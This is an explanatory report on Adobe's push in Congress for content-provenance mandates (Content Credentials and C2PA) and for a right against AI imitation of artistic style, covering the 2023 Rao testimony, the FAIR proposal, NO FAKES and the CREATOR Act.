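# Adobe's federal advocacy on content provenance and AI impersonation: the 2023 Rao testimony, the FAIR Act proposal and the COPIED Act

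## What are Content Credentials, and why did Adobe take them to Congress?

Adobe is the American software company that makes Photoshop and created the PDF format. Since July 2023, when its general counsel, Dana Rao, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, the company has asked Congress to require that digital pictures, video and sound carry a record of their origin. It has also asked for a law that would let artists sue people who use AI to imitate their style for profit.

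Adobe already has a technology for recording a file's origin, called Content Credentials. It attaches signed, machine-readable information to the file about who made it, with what tools and with what edits. *Written Testimony of Dana Rao* (Rao, 2023) likens it to a nutrition label. The technology is open to anyone, but using it is voluntary. A picture keeps its credential only if every website it passes through leaves the credential in place, and Adobe doesn't own the big social networks.

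### Making and checking a credential

A standards body called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the technical rules. The first consumer camera to ship with the technology was the Leica M11-P, in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Suppose a photographer uses one to take a picture of a flooded street. The process C2PA describes would then run as follows.

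1. The camera records facts about the picture, such as the time and the device. C2PA calls each such statement an assertion.
2. The camera computes a hash of the picture. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file's data, and any change to the data, however small, produces a different string. The camera stores the hash with the assertions, so that the record fits this picture and no other.
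3. The camera signs the whole package with a private key, a secret code that it holds. A matching public key lets anyone check the signature without being able to produce one. Engineers call the signed package a manifest; "Content Credential" is the everyday name for it.
4. The camera embeds the manifest in the image file. If the photographer later brightens the sky in Photoshop, Photoshop can add a new signed manifest that lists the edit. If an AI tool did the work, a dedicated field marks that too.
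5. A reader opens the picture in software that understands credentials. The software recomputes the hash, compares it with the stored one, checks the signature and looks for the signer on a list of trusted signers. If everything matches, it shows a badge or icon.

If someone alters the picture after it is signed, it no longer matches the manifest, and the software reports the mismatch. The process does not prevent anyone from altering the picture or deleting the manifest.

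The photographer can also add a name and a Do Not Train tag, which asks AI developers to leave the picture out of their training data. C2PA's core standard does not cover personal identity, so a verified name depends on an extension to the standard. Credentials, unlike digital rights management, do not restrict what people do with a file, so the tag works only if a developer's web crawler looks for it and the developer chooses to honour it.

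### What a website strips out

The photographer now posts the flood picture to a social network. The network makes a smaller copy for phone screens and writes it to a new file without the metadata. The picture looks the same, but the time, the camera, the list of edits, the photographer's name and the training request are gone. Software that checks the copy finds no manifest, just as it would with an AI-generated flood picture that never had one. Someone else can download the photograph and post it as their own, and nothing in the file will show that it isn't theirs.

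Files ordinarily lose their credentials as they circulate online. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists screenshots, re-encoding and most upload routes among the causes. For the Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters generated a video with Sora, OpenAI's video app, confirmed that the file carried a credential with the words "Issued by OpenAI", and posted it to eight platforms using the default settings. All eight removed the credential. Only YouTube gave any sign that the video was not real, in a description that viewers had to click to open. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own YouTube, Instagram and LinkedIn, were on C2PA's steering committee at the time.

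A later audit used a less demanding test, counting how often platforms visibly labelled AI content, regardless of what they then did with the metadata. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, published in March 2026, a reporter made more than 200 AI images and videos and posted them to five platforms that had promised to label such material. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, at 67%. YouTube labelled about half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since Indicator's first audit in October 2025. Platforms miss some AI content partly because they read different signals. For example, Pinterest detected OpenAI's C2PA metadata but missed Google's, according to *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* by IPTC, which sets metadata standards for the news industry.

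C2PA has a partial remedy for stripping, called durable credentials. The creator's software hides an invisible watermark in the picture or stores a fingerprint of it, and a copy of the manifest is kept in an online store. If the file has no manifest, viewing software can use the watermark or fingerprint to look up the copy. In the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) recommend pairing signed manifests with watermarks, and consider fingerprints too unreliable for results shown to the public. The remedy works only if someone maintains the store and the site or app showing the picture runs the check.

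An artist or a camera maker can attach a credential without anyone's permission, but the platforms decide whether the public sees it. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that the platforms had the talent to adopt the standard immediately and needed only the will. Testifying for Adobe, Rao asked Congress to require platforms to keep the credentials they receive.

### What a valid credential leaves open

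The credential would be just as valid if the photographer had staged the flood on a film set and passed it off as real. It would show that a particular camera took the picture at a particular time and that nobody had changed it since. C2PA itself states that provenance alone cannot establish whether content is true or accurate. Young and colleagues note that a reader who has verified the signature still has to decide whether to believe the signer. A missing credential also proves little, because credentials are optional and easily lost.

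In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first comprehensive independent security analysis of Content Credentials, and conclude that the system does not meet its own security claims. In one of their examples, a photographer had used a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI-generated image as though the camera had taken it. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but Adobe's inspection tool still showed the signature as valid, while another approved tool showed it as invalid. The C2PA rules make checking for revoked certificates optional. In another test, the team changed the GPS location in a picture from a Google Pixel 10 Pro, and the checking software displayed the false location without a warning, because the standard allows some parts of a file to be left out of the hash. An image from a pilot project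 by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 and failed it a year later, though the file had not changed.

Golaszewski and colleagues still call C2PA a promising idea, but they advise against using it for high-stakes purposes such as journalism, financial disclosure and legal evidence until its designers fix it. They note that version 2.3 of the standard, from January 2026, adopted some of their suggestions. Young and colleagues, whose employer co-founded C2PA, concede part of the criticism. They do not think a conventional offline camera can give high-confidence results without specially protected hardware. These weaknesses matter most to newsrooms and courts. Stripping is a bigger threat to an illustrator who wants credit for a drawing, because a thief can delete the illustrator's name without having to forge anything.

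### The coalition and the standards body

Adobe founded the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI) in 2019 as a coalition that promotes Content Credentials, teaches developers to use them and gives away open-source tools. In 2021, six companies, including Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, formed C2PA to write a common standard, drawing on the CAI's work and on Project Origin, a parallel effort by the BBC and Microsoft. Neither the CAI nor C2PA is a government body. C2PA also runs a programme that certifies products. According to Golaszewski and colleagues, the programme relies largely on makers' own reports of compliance.

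Rao told the Senate in July 2023 that the CAI had 1,500 members, including Microsoft, Nikon, Leica, the BBC and the Washington Post. By June 2026 it had more than 6,000, according to Adobe's *The CREATOR Act is the protection artists need*. Membership is a loose measure of adoption, since companies can join without shipping anything, as the platform tests suggest. The CAI's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* gives better evidence by citing two products released with credentials in 2025, Google's Pixel 10 phone and a professional Sony video camera. C2PA (2026) announced in July that the video platform TikTok had joined its steering committee.

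### The state of the law

Credentials can show who made a picture, but they give the maker no new right over it. Adobe's proposals depend on three areas of American law for that right.

Copyright protects a particular work but not its style. The Copyright Act excludes ideas, methods and concepts from protection. Rao gave the example that nobody can own the idea of a book, but a painter can own a painting of one. An illustrator can sue over an AI image that is substantially similar to one of her drawings, but she generally has no copyright claim over a new image that imitates her style without copying any of them. Adobe has an interest in describing this as a gap, but its description of the law is conventional.

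The second area is fair use, the statutory exception that permits some copying without permission, for purposes such as parody, research and "transformative" uses that turn a work into something different. If training an AI model on copyrighted pictures is fair use, artists cannot stop it by refusing a licence, so a Do Not Train tag or a new right against imitation becomes much more valuable to them. In 2023 no court had settled the question. Rao thought that training would typically count as transformative, because a model is software and very different from a picture, but left open what should happen when a model's output comes too close to a work it was trained on. In June 2025 a federal judge found that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but its library of pirated copies was not (Techdirt, *Judge Alsup*, 2025). The first appeals court to rule on AI training rejected the defence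 in September 2026, in a case about a legal search engine without generative AI (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit*, 2026). The authors' and newspapers' litigation against OpenAI still awaited a ruling in November 2026 (Hendrix, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, 2026). The visual artists' suit against Stability AI and Midjourney has its main hearing in September 2027 (PayAuthors, *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing*, 2026).

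Finally, the right of publicity lets people control the commercial use of their name, image, likeness or voice. It exists mainly in state law, and states differ on whom it protects, what it covers and how long it lasts. California's protection lasts 70 years after death and New York's lasts 40. Tennessee rewrote its statute in 2024 to address AI voice imitation, while some states have no statute and leave the matter to judges. An artist whose face appears in an AI-made advertisement may therefore have a strong claim in one state and a weak one in another. The right usually gives an artist no claim when an advertisement imitates only their drawing style, because a style is not a likeness or a voice.

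### Adobe's commercial position

Adobe has business interests on several sides of these questions. It sells Photoshop, Illustrator and Premiere to artists and designers, whose work AI can imitate. It also sells its own image generator, Firefly, which it launched in March 2023. It leads the coalition behind the technology it wants Congress to require, and it sells Content Authenticity for Enterprise, a product built around that technology, to large companies.

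Adobe trained the first Firefly model only on licensed pictures from its own stock photography collection, and markets it as safe for commercial use. Stricter rules on training or imitation would probably cost Adobe less than they would cost competitors that gathered their pictures from the open web. Rao also told the Senate that Adobe was testing a service in which customers would pay to generate images in a participating artist's style. That service would be easier to sell if the law stopped people from imitating the artist's style for free.

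However, the C2PA standard is royalty-free, so a mandate would not bring Adobe licence fees from its rivals. In the same testimony, Rao urged governments to support AI developers' access to data, which a company that only wanted to hold back other developers would be unlikely to do. Adobe's interests overlap considerably with its customers' here, and the proposals should be judged on what they propose.

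### When a bill lapses

Each Congress lasts two years, ending on January 3 of an odd-numbered year. A bill lapses if it has not passed both the House and the Senate by then. Its sponsors can introduce the same text in the next Congress, but it receives a new number and starts over, even if a committee had already approved it.

Rao testified to the 118th Congress. The first version of the COPIED Act, a Senate provenance bill from July 2024, expired when that Congress ended in January 2025. As of early December 2026, the 119th Congress has until January 3, 2027 to pass the second version of the COPIED Act and the CREATOR Act, the House bill on AI imitation of visual style that Adobe endorsed in June.

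## What did Dana Rao ask the Senate for in July 2023?

On July 12, 2023, the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Intellectual Property held a hearing on AI and copyright. Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, chaired it, and Thom Tillis of North Carolina was the senior Republican. They were collecting ideas for legislation and had no bill to debate.

Rao had been Adobe's general counsel since June 2018. Before that he spent 11 years at Microsoft and six running Adobe's intellectual property and litigation work, according to Adobe's *Dana Rao*. By 2023 he was also "chief trust officer", overseeing security, policy and the Content Authenticity Initiative. He stepped down in the fall of 2024, according to *Louise Pentland Joins Adobe as Chief Legal Officer Amid Strategic Shift*. Gloria Chen, the head of personnel, filled in until Adobe hired Louise Pentland from Roku in May 2025, according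 to Global Legal Post's *Photoshop-maker Adobe taps streaming platform Roku for next legal chief*. Pentland's job includes government relations.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2024), lists four witnesses besides Rao. Karla Ortiz, a concept artist who helped design Marvel's Doctor Strange, was suing Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Ben Brooks, Stability AI's head of public policy, sat on the same panel. Jeffrey Harleston was general counsel of Universal Music Group, and Matthew Sag was a law professor at Emory University who specialises in fair use.

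### Access to training data

Rao defended wide access to data, arguing that a model trained on more pictures produces more accurate and less biased results. He told the senators that when Adobe first typed "lawyer" into Firefly, it produced only white men. Adobe's ethics team tests the model with hundreds of such prompts. If the results are skewed, Adobe adds more varied pictures or a filter that forces a wider range of results.

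Rao considered training typically a transformative use because, by his account, the developer extracts facts from the pictures and uses them to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. He said the model does not paste together stored pictures. Sag largely agreed, and called training a "non-expressive" use, like a search engine's indexing, so long as the output does not resemble the input too closely. He acknowledged that developers copy works when they assemble a dataset and need fair use to excuse that copying.

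The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, disputed that excuse in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Senate IP Subcommittee's AI Hearing*. It argued that the Supreme Court's *Warhol v. Goldsmith* decision had made transformation only one consideration among several, and that Sag gave too little weight to AI output competing with the originals. *Written Testimony of Karla Ortiz* (2023) cited a study in which about 1.88% of generated images closely reproduced training images.

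Adobe had avoided the dispute by training Firefly on licensed images. Coons asked whether this had a downside, and Rao said its engineers had to work harder to reach the quality they wanted. When Senator Amy Klobuchar asked whether a company could build a sophisticated model using copyrighted material only with consent, he said Adobe had already done it. That answer weakens his case for wide access, and the Copyright Alliance urged other developers to follow Adobe's example. In his written answers after the hearing, *Questions from Senator Tillis for Dana Rao*, Rao said access mattered most where no large licensed collection was available. Adobe had a stock library of hundreds of millions of images, an advantage few AI developers shared.

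### Four uses for Content Credentials

Rao asked Congress to support the Do Not Train tag. He also wanted artists to be able to use credentials as evidence of which parts of a picture they had made. American copyright protects only human authorship. If someone types "cat driving a 1950s car through the desert", Rao explained, the AI decides whether the cat is a Siamese or a tabby and how many cactuses to draw, so the person may have no copyright in the result. If an artist then repaints the car and adds mountains by hand, those additions should qualify for copyright, but the artist has to prove who did what, and could use a credential's list of edits to do so.

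This depends on credentials that distinguish a small AI edit from a fully generated image. In November 2026 the New York Times told its freelance photographers not to use Photoshop 2027 on its assignments. The newspaper feared that features using AI in ways users might not notice would label their photographs as AI-generated, according to *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* (2026). Adobe says that the law requires the labels and that users can't turn them off. Rao had anticipated this problem when he told Tillis that most images would soon be part human and part AI, which raised the question of what a disclosure would tell viewers.

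To address metadata stripping, Rao asked in his written testimony only that platforms maintain an artist's attribution. In his later answers, he asked that "any product or platform" be required to preserve provenance metadata and display it. The difference matters to artists because a platform could keep a name in the file without ever showing it to viewers.

Rao's broadest request was that AI legislation include provenance requirements for everyone who makes, uses or distributes content. He did not explain what an individual photographer would have to do, or whether someone could lawfully publish a picture without a credential. In his written answers, he asked Congress only to "support" provenance standards, though he also asked for the firm duty on platforms. Klobuchar doubted that labels would be enough for political deepfakes. She said a notice at the end does not help the candidate if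 viewers believe the fake is real.

### Carrying the tag and obeying it

Coons asked whether Congress should make sure artists can opt out of AI training. Rao described the Do Not Train tag, and Coons asked, "Should we require that?" Rao answered that Congress had an opportunity to mandate "the carrying of a tag like that" wherever the content goes, since carrying it was voluntary.

Rao described a duty to carry the tag, which would fall mainly on platforms, and not a duty for AI developers to obey it. If Congress had enacted only what he described, a social network would have had to leave the tag on a photographer's picture, but an AI company could still have read the tag and trained on the picture, unless copyright law prohibited it.

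Rao wanted developers to obey the tag, and said that industry and government support could ensure that crawlers "read and respect" it. But he did not ask for a penalty for ignoring it, or for a right that artists could enforce in court. Fox Business' *Adobe tells Congress to give artists the right to block AI* accurately quotes his remark about carrying the tag, but its headline and opening present the remark as support for a legal right to stop AI companies from training on an artist's work.

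European law comes closer to such a right. Brooks told Coons that the European Union permits commercial text and data mining but requires developers to respect machine-readable opt-outs. Sag thought this approach had some merit, and noted that the opt-outs do not bind researchers at proper research institutions.

### Opt-out or prior consent

Even a binding tag would treat an artist's silence as permission. Ortiz and Harleston wanted developers to ask first.

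Stability AI had trained Stable Diffusion on about two billion images without paying for them. Brooks said the company had since received opt-out requests covering more than 160 million images and was removing these from the data for upcoming models. However, he said some new releases were only adjusted versions of an older model and might keep what it had learned. This supported Ortiz's objection that an opt-out comes too late once a company has trained on a picture. She wrote that removing what a leading model had learned from particular works was not feasible without destroying the model and starting again.

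Ortiz also objected to the work artists would have to do to opt out. They would have to find their pictures among billions, check again whenever a company released a model, and deal with copies uploaded by other people. Some would never learn that they needed to opt out. She proposed that developers start with works in the public domain, which nobody owns, and license anything more.

Rao's tag would save artists some of this work, because they could set it once instead of writing to every developer. It also improves on robots.txt, a file websites use to tell crawlers what to skip. The Copyright Alliance complained that artists who use robots.txt can vanish from search results, whereas the tag applies only to AI. But the tag can't cover pictures posted before it existed, or a stranger's untagged copy.

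Harleston told Senator Mazie Hirono that developers should need every artist's consent, and that the numbers were manageable because licensed music services already take in millions of songs a week. The comparison is weaker for pictures, because a few large companies control much of the world's recorded music, while the pictures on the open web belong to a vast number of people, many of them hard to identify. Harleston also said that some artists refuse a use at any price, as the Beatles did for years with streaming.

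The Copyright Alliance argued that an opt-out reverses the normal rule of copyright, under which the user must ask the owner for permission. The argument is correct if training infringes copyright, but if training is fair use, a binding opt-out would give artists more control than they have now. Sag warned that overly strict rules would drive AI development abroad.

Rao preferred to keep data accessible and give artists a right to sue people who use AI to impersonate their work. Artists would receive nothing for the training itself. He never proposed making Adobe's own licensing practice compulsory, and he said in his written answers that he had not yet seen a licensing scheme that appeared to solve the problem of paying creators.

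### Disclosure and regulation by risk

Tillis asked whether AI companies should publish records of everything they train on. Rao suggested requiring them only to name any known datasets or accurately describe the types of data, such as user data or works in the public domain. He reasoned that developers often build on other people's models and merged datasets, and may not know everything in them.

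An illustrator reading such a disclosure might learn that a model's training data included copyrighted pictures, but not whether hers were among them. She would also struggle to tell whether the developer had obeyed her Do Not Train tag. Ortiz told the senators that most of the proposed remedies could not work unless artists knew what was in the dataset, and Harleston made a similar point about opting out.

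Rao also recommended that regulators focus on high-risk uses of AI, such as decisions about health, employment, housing and finance. He wrote that they should judge each use separately instead of applying the same standards to every general-purpose system. An ordinary image generator would probably face little scrutiny under this approach, so artists would depend on the specific protections he proposed for them.

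### What Adobe trained Firefly on

Rao gave inconsistent accounts of Firefly's training data. In his written testimony, he said that Adobe had used only licensed images from Adobe Stock and might add openly licensed and public-domain images later. He listed all three as current sources in his opening statement, but then told Coons that the version on the web used only Adobe Stock. He gave both accounts in his later answers.

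None of them mentioned AI-generated pictures. In April 2024, Bloomberg Government's *Adobe's 'Ethical' AI Firefly Used Rivals' AI Images for Training* reported that Adobe had trained Firefly partly on images from competing generators, including Midjourney, which contributors had uploaded to Adobe Stock. According to Shibu's *Adobe's Firefly Image Generator Was Partially Trained on AI Images From Midjourney*, Adobe put their share of the training images at about 5% and had paid the contributors bonuses. Adobe replied that every picture submitted to Adobe Stock goes through moderation, as Tom's Guide's *Adobe Firefly used thousands of Midjourney images in training* reported. Ortiz had raised the possibility of AI-generated training images in her testimony nine months earlier.

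Adobe could still say it had a licence for these pictures. But Midjourney was trained on pictures scraped from the web, so Firefly benefited indirectly from the practice Adobe claimed in its advertising to avoid. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Adobe's 'Ethical' Firefly AI Was Trained on Midjourney Images* (2024), the Harvard law professor Rebecca Tushnet thought the AI images probably did not make Firefly less safe for commercial use, though they undermined the idea that it was unique.

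Not every contributor who licensed work to Adobe had agreed to AI training in advance. Ortiz testified that Adobe had never asked its stock contributors to opt in and gave them no way to opt out. Some had uploaded their work before AI training existed, and Adobe later changed the licence agreement, according to Evergreen State College's *Adobe AI Model Training and Content Analysis*. When Tillis described Adobe's approach as "opt-in" in a written question, Rao did not correct him.

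### What became of the Do Not Train tag

Rao told the Senate that the tag was part of the C2PA standard, which was true at the time. It let creators mark a picture as allowed, not allowed or allowed with conditions for each of several uses, including AI training and data mining. By March 2024 the tag had moved to a separate group concerned with identity and ownership, as Adobe's Rosenthol (2024) told a web standards mailing list. C2PA (2026) said in January that its standard had no such tag and that the subject was outside its scope, although other groups could add one.

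Few publishers have adopted the new version. IPTC's *CAWG Training and Data Mining Assertion* reports a survey of 502 publishers in which only IPTC's own website had images with the tag, and it had four.

Adobe has tried to persuade AI companies to honour the tag voluntarily. Andy Parsons, who leads its work on content authenticity, told Tech Brew (2024) that this was "not a hard negotiation", because a few opt-outs would probably not harm a model's quality. In April 2025 Adobe released a public test version of an app that lets artists set the tag themselves. When asked at a demonstration that month, Parsons said no other AI company had promised to respect the tag, according to Creative Boom's *Why I think Adobe's approach to AI is worth supporting*.

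Adobe's *Content Credentials generative AI training and usage preference* (2025) lists only two supporters, Firefly and Spawning, which makes opt-out tools for artists. In the app, Adobe words this preference tag as a request. To use it, an artist must supply a verified name or a linked social media account. The artist then cannot sell the tagged work through Adobe Stock, because Adobe trains Firefly on that collection.

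The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, is working on a common vocabulary for such preferences. Its latest listed draft is from April 2026. The charter of its AI Preferences (aipref) working group excludes technical enforcement and auditing of AI training, so the new standard would not force developers to comply either.

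## How would a right against AI imitation of style work, and what became of it?

Adobe's other main request was a new right to sue, which Rao called the Federal Anti-Impersonation Right, or FAIR. Ortiz had just described the problem to the senators, saying that users had typed her name into AI image generators thousands of times and one Polish artist's name more than 400,000 times.

### What an artist would have to prove

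Rao proposed in his written testimony that artists be allowed to sue anyone who intentionally and commercially used AI to impersonate their work. An artist who won could receive statutory damages, which are sums set by law, without proving an actual loss. This matters because an illustrator can rarely show which commissions she lost to an imitator.

In Adobe's *The FAIR Act* (2023), a September blog post quoted by The Fashion Law, he gave one example of imitation that should be allowed and one that should not. Someone who explores another artist's style, builds on it in a unique way and sells the result under their own name should be free to continue, but not someone who types an artist's name into a prompt and passes off the output for financial benefit. Many real cases would fall between the two, such as when a seller types the artist's name but openly sells the picture as their own.

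In his written testimony, Rao limited FAIR to style and suggested a separate right of publicity for likeness, but at the hearing he told Coons that FAIR would cover both and would protect everybody, including Sag, from deepfakes. He left the legal test to Congress, so FAIR never had a definition of style.

Rao told Tillis in his written answers that the person misusing the tool should be accountable, and that contracts between users and providers should typically settle whether the tool's maker was also liable. Meyer (2023), in *Adobe wants victims of GenAI impersonation to sue the impersonator*, pointed out that this approach would benefit Adobe and its peers. Rao (2023), in *Why AI?*, argued that Firefly's training data made style impersonation less likely than with tools trained on the open web. He now acknowledged that Firefly's sources included "moderated generative AI content".

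### The argument over remedies

Sag supported a federal right over name, image and likeness, enforced through court orders and compensation for actual losses. He opposed statutory damages, which he called "a honeypot for opportunistic lawyers", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript. Rothman (2023), a legal scholar who has written a book on the right of publicity, disagreed in *Federal Right of Publicity Takes Center Stage in Senate Hearing on AI*. She argued that statutory damages are usually the best way, and sometimes the only way, for ordinary people to recover money and get a lawyer. Her point is hard to answer when an imitator has made only a few hundred dollars, because few lawyers would take the case for a share of that.

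Harleston objected to the commercial test. He said deepfakes had used the voices of some Universal artists for lyrics they would never have sung, and that this can ruin a career even if nobody makes money from it. Brooks was open to legislation on likeness, especially voices, but said it was hard to separate improper use from "free experimentation with style". He thought courts might have to decide case by case.

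No member of Congress appears to have introduced a bill under the FAIR name. The first bills dealt with voice and likeness, on which the witnesses had disagreed less.

### PADRA and NO FAKES

In December 2024 Representative Darrell Issa, a California Republican, introduced the Preventing Abuse of Digital Replicas Act (PADRA). Adobe welcomed it in a 2024 post, *An artist's style is precious*, though the bill covered likeness and voice rather than style. In *Striking the right bargain for creativity and innovation*, an article it sponsored on Axios, Adobe supported PADRA and called separately for a broader right to cover signature styles. The December bill lapsed about two weeks after its introduction, when the 118th Congress ended.

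The NO FAKES Act would create a federal right over a person's voice and likeness. It does not explicitly address visual style, according to Axios' *Bipartisan members introduce new bill to protect creators from AI style theft*. Adobe made the same complaint about some new voice and likeness proposals, without naming NO FAKES, when it endorsed the CREATOR Act in June 2026.

NO FAKES has made more progress than any bill on style. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on June 18, 2026 (McDermott, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*). The bill, S. 4591 (Council for Innovation Promotion, 2026), would make platforms remove deepfakes that the person portrayed had not licensed (Roll Call, 2026, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*). Trendacosta, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called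 it another layer of internet censorship (2026, *Tell Congress*). Lawmakers were still debating it in late November (Galindo, 2026, *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*).

### What the CREATOR Act would prohibit

Representative Beth Van Duyne, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill on style itself on June 2, 2026, with the Democrats Yvette Clarke of New York and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina. Axios reported that Adobe was championing it. Van Duyne's office published endorsements from the Graphic Artists Guild, several artists and the Business Software Alliance, a trade group to which Adobe belongs.

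Under U.S. House of Representatives' *CREATOR Act* (2026), visual artists would have the exclusive right to authorise the sale or public distribution of a "stylistic impersonation". A picture must pass two tests to count as one:

1. Someone made it entirely or materially with AI, and deliberately aimed to copy the visual characteristics that the public associates with a particular artist. A prompt containing the artist's name is evidence of this.
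2. It reproduces a combination of those characteristics in a way that is likely either to mislead a reasonable viewer about its source or approval, or to affect the market for the artist's work.

The bill's wording about the market means it could apply to sellers who deceive nobody. If a seller labels every print "made with AI, not by the artist", the artist may still lose sales. Adobe describes the target as a bad actor who uses AI "to fake an artist's identity", which is narrower than the bill's text.

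The seller must also have known that the picture met this definition, or have deliberately avoided confirming it. Read literally, this test is hard to meet, because a seller might admit to copying an artist but deny knowing that the copy was likely to affect the artist's market.

The bill covers only still images, including photographs and paintings. An animator has no claim if someone imitates her style in a video.

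Like FAIR, the bill makes liability depend on AI use and intent, and it provides statutory damages. It leaves out likeness, and it is looser than FAIR about commercial gain, because its definition of public distribution includes posting a picture for free. Adobe says the bill does not restrict fan work, but the bill's exclusions don't mention it. A fan who posted an AI imitation could face a court order to remove it, though not statutory damages, which require commercial exploitation.

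The bill also goes further than FAIR in making toolmakers liable. An artist could sue a company that built an app to imitate particular artists and promoted it for that purpose. But the maker of a general-purpose system would be liable for providing it only if the company had both configured the system to imitate a specific artist and expressly marketed that ability. Landymore's *New Law Would Give Artists Sweeping Protections Against AI Stealing Their Work* therefore overstates the bill's reach when it reports that artists could sue AI platforms that allow imitation.

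As The Dieline's *How The CREATOR Act Does and Doesn’t Protect Creators From AI Theft* points out, the bill would not stop companies from training on an artist's work without consent. Artists could not sue under it over training alone. A model's ability to imitate an artist also would not count as evidence that the developer trained it on that artist's pictures. The bill does not expressly limit this evidence rule to lawsuits brought under it, so an AI company might cite the rule in a copyright case. A court could reject that argument because another clause preserves existing copyright law.

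### An example: twelve prints

Suppose a seller types an illustrator's name into an image generator, makes 12 different pictures in her style and sells one print of each for $40. Her style is well known, he knows he is copying it, and some customers buy his prints instead of hers.

The bill allows $10,000 to $100,000 per work against a commercial actor who intentionally engages in stylistic impersonation. The seller, who took in $480, could face $120,000 to $1.2 million for 12 works. If the court finds a willful violation with intentional targeting, the range is $50,000 to $150,000 per work, or $600,000 to $1.8 million in total.

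The difference between the two levels is unclear, since a seller who typed her name has arguably targeted her already. The court must consider the scale of the sales and their effect on her, but it cannot award statutory damages below the minimum. The number of different pictures matters more than the number of prints, so if he had sold 12 copies of one picture, the lower range would be $10,000 to $100,000 in total.

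Small changes to the facts would defeat her claim:

- **He paints the pictures by hand.** The bill does not apply without AI.
- **He asks only for "soft watercolour, like an old children's book".** Nobody owns a genre or a commonly used style. However, leaving out her name would not protect him if he described her distinctive features instead.
- **She is new to the profession.** If the public does not yet associate those features with her, she has no protected style.
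- **He buys the pictures from someone else and has no idea whose style they copy.** He would be liable only if he had deliberately avoided finding out.
- **The pictures are a parody of her work.** The bill excludes these unless he sells them with the intention of misleading buyers about their source.
- **She sues the company that made the image generator.** The general-purpose shield protects it.

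She would also have to prove what he did. This would be easy if he put her name in the listing. Otherwise she would need his prompts, and might have to sue before she could see them.

Adobe's own example is a less clear case. An AI platform sent Fabiola Lara, an illustrator in Philadelphia, imitations of her work to showcase its technology. Sending them to her privately might not be public distribution, and a court would have to decide whether a sales pitch was commercial exploitation.

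### Defining and owning a style

James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Politico that "style" can mean features common to a genre or features recognisably belonging to one person. The intellectual property lawyer Mark Lee thought the term so ambiguous that the law would be unenforceable. Landymore reports both comments.

The bill tries to meet this objection by requiring a combination of features that appears consistently in an artist's public work. Van Duyne told Axios that an ordinary person could easily recognise an imitation. That may be true for highly distinctive artists, but most artists' work is harder to tell apart. *Copping My Style* (Smith, 2026) gives Keith Haring as an example of a highly distinctive artist. The intent requirement helps more, because whether someone typed an artist's name is a question of fact. A jury would still have to decide whether the picture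 reproduced enough of the artist's features.

Smith compares the bill to the "Blurred Lines" case, in which Marvin Gaye's estate sued over a song that Smith says copied a general style, not a specific melody. He says musicians now credit other songwriters in advance to avoid such claims, and he fears the same will happen in visual art. The bill is narrower because it covers only deliberate imitation made with AI. But estates could sue under it too, since the right would last for the artist's life plus 10 years and heirs could renew it for up to 50 years after death.

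Landymore also asks whether a company like Disney could claim a style. The right would begin with a human artist, but a company could acquire it through a written assignment. Rothman had warned in 2023 that a transferable publicity right can leave people more open to exploitation. The Copyright Office recommended banning outright assignments of rights over digital replicas, according to Authors Alliance. The CREATOR Act has no such ban, so a publisher could demand an illustrator's style right as a condition of hiring her, then license her style to an AI company.

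### Free speech

The Copyright Office also rejected extending a digital replica right to artistic style. Authors Alliance agreed, arguing that creators have always built on existing styles and that even a well-defined right would obstruct new work. TRAILS's *AI Imitating Artist ‘Style’ Drives Call to Rethink Copyright Law* reports that some lawyers disagree, arguing that individual style now needs protection because nobody could previously imitate it so well or so cheaply.

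The bill exempts artists who imitate each other without AI. However, Rao expected most images to become part human and part AI. If he was right, the exemption will cover less work every year.

Grimmelmann warned that without a fair use exception, the law could punish someone who used another artist's style as the starting point for something original. The bill excludes commentary, teaching, news reporting and some parody, but has no general defence for transformative work. It also states that it does not restrict speech protected by the First Amendment, but this adds little because Congress could not restrict that speech anyway.

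Websites could remove pictures without a court ruling. To keep its legal protection, a site must act quickly on a valid notice from an artist, but it does not have to search for other imitations. The person who posted the picture can object under penalty of perjury. The site may then restore it after 10 to 14 business days unless the artist goes to court.

Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim in a notice would owe at least $5,000, plus losses and legal fees. Failing to assess the picture properly may count as a knowing falsehood. The penalty should discourage careless notices, but it may also deter an illustrator who isn't sure whether an imitation meets the definition.

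### Who could afford to sue, and whom

Klobuchar said at the 2023 hearing that artists don't have a general counsel and can't start a major lawsuit on their own. Many creatives fear that well-funded companies would defeat their claims, according to My Modern Met's *This New Law Could Finally Give Artists Legal Protection Against AI Theft*. The bill's high statutory damages would help artists find lawyers, but it does not provide for winning artists to recover legal fees, although it does for people harmed by false notices. Clarke told Axios that an independent arbitrator should assess claims, but the bill doesn't create one.

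A large award is also worth little if the seller cannot pay it, and the bill would mostly expose individual sellers to liability while protecting the companies with the most money. A reasonable argument for this is that, as Brooks told the Senate, whether a use is improper depends on what the user does with the picture, which a toolmaker cannot always know. Still, Adobe would benefit in two ways, since Firefly would probably qualify as a general-purpose system and Adobe Stock as a website hosting other people's pictures.

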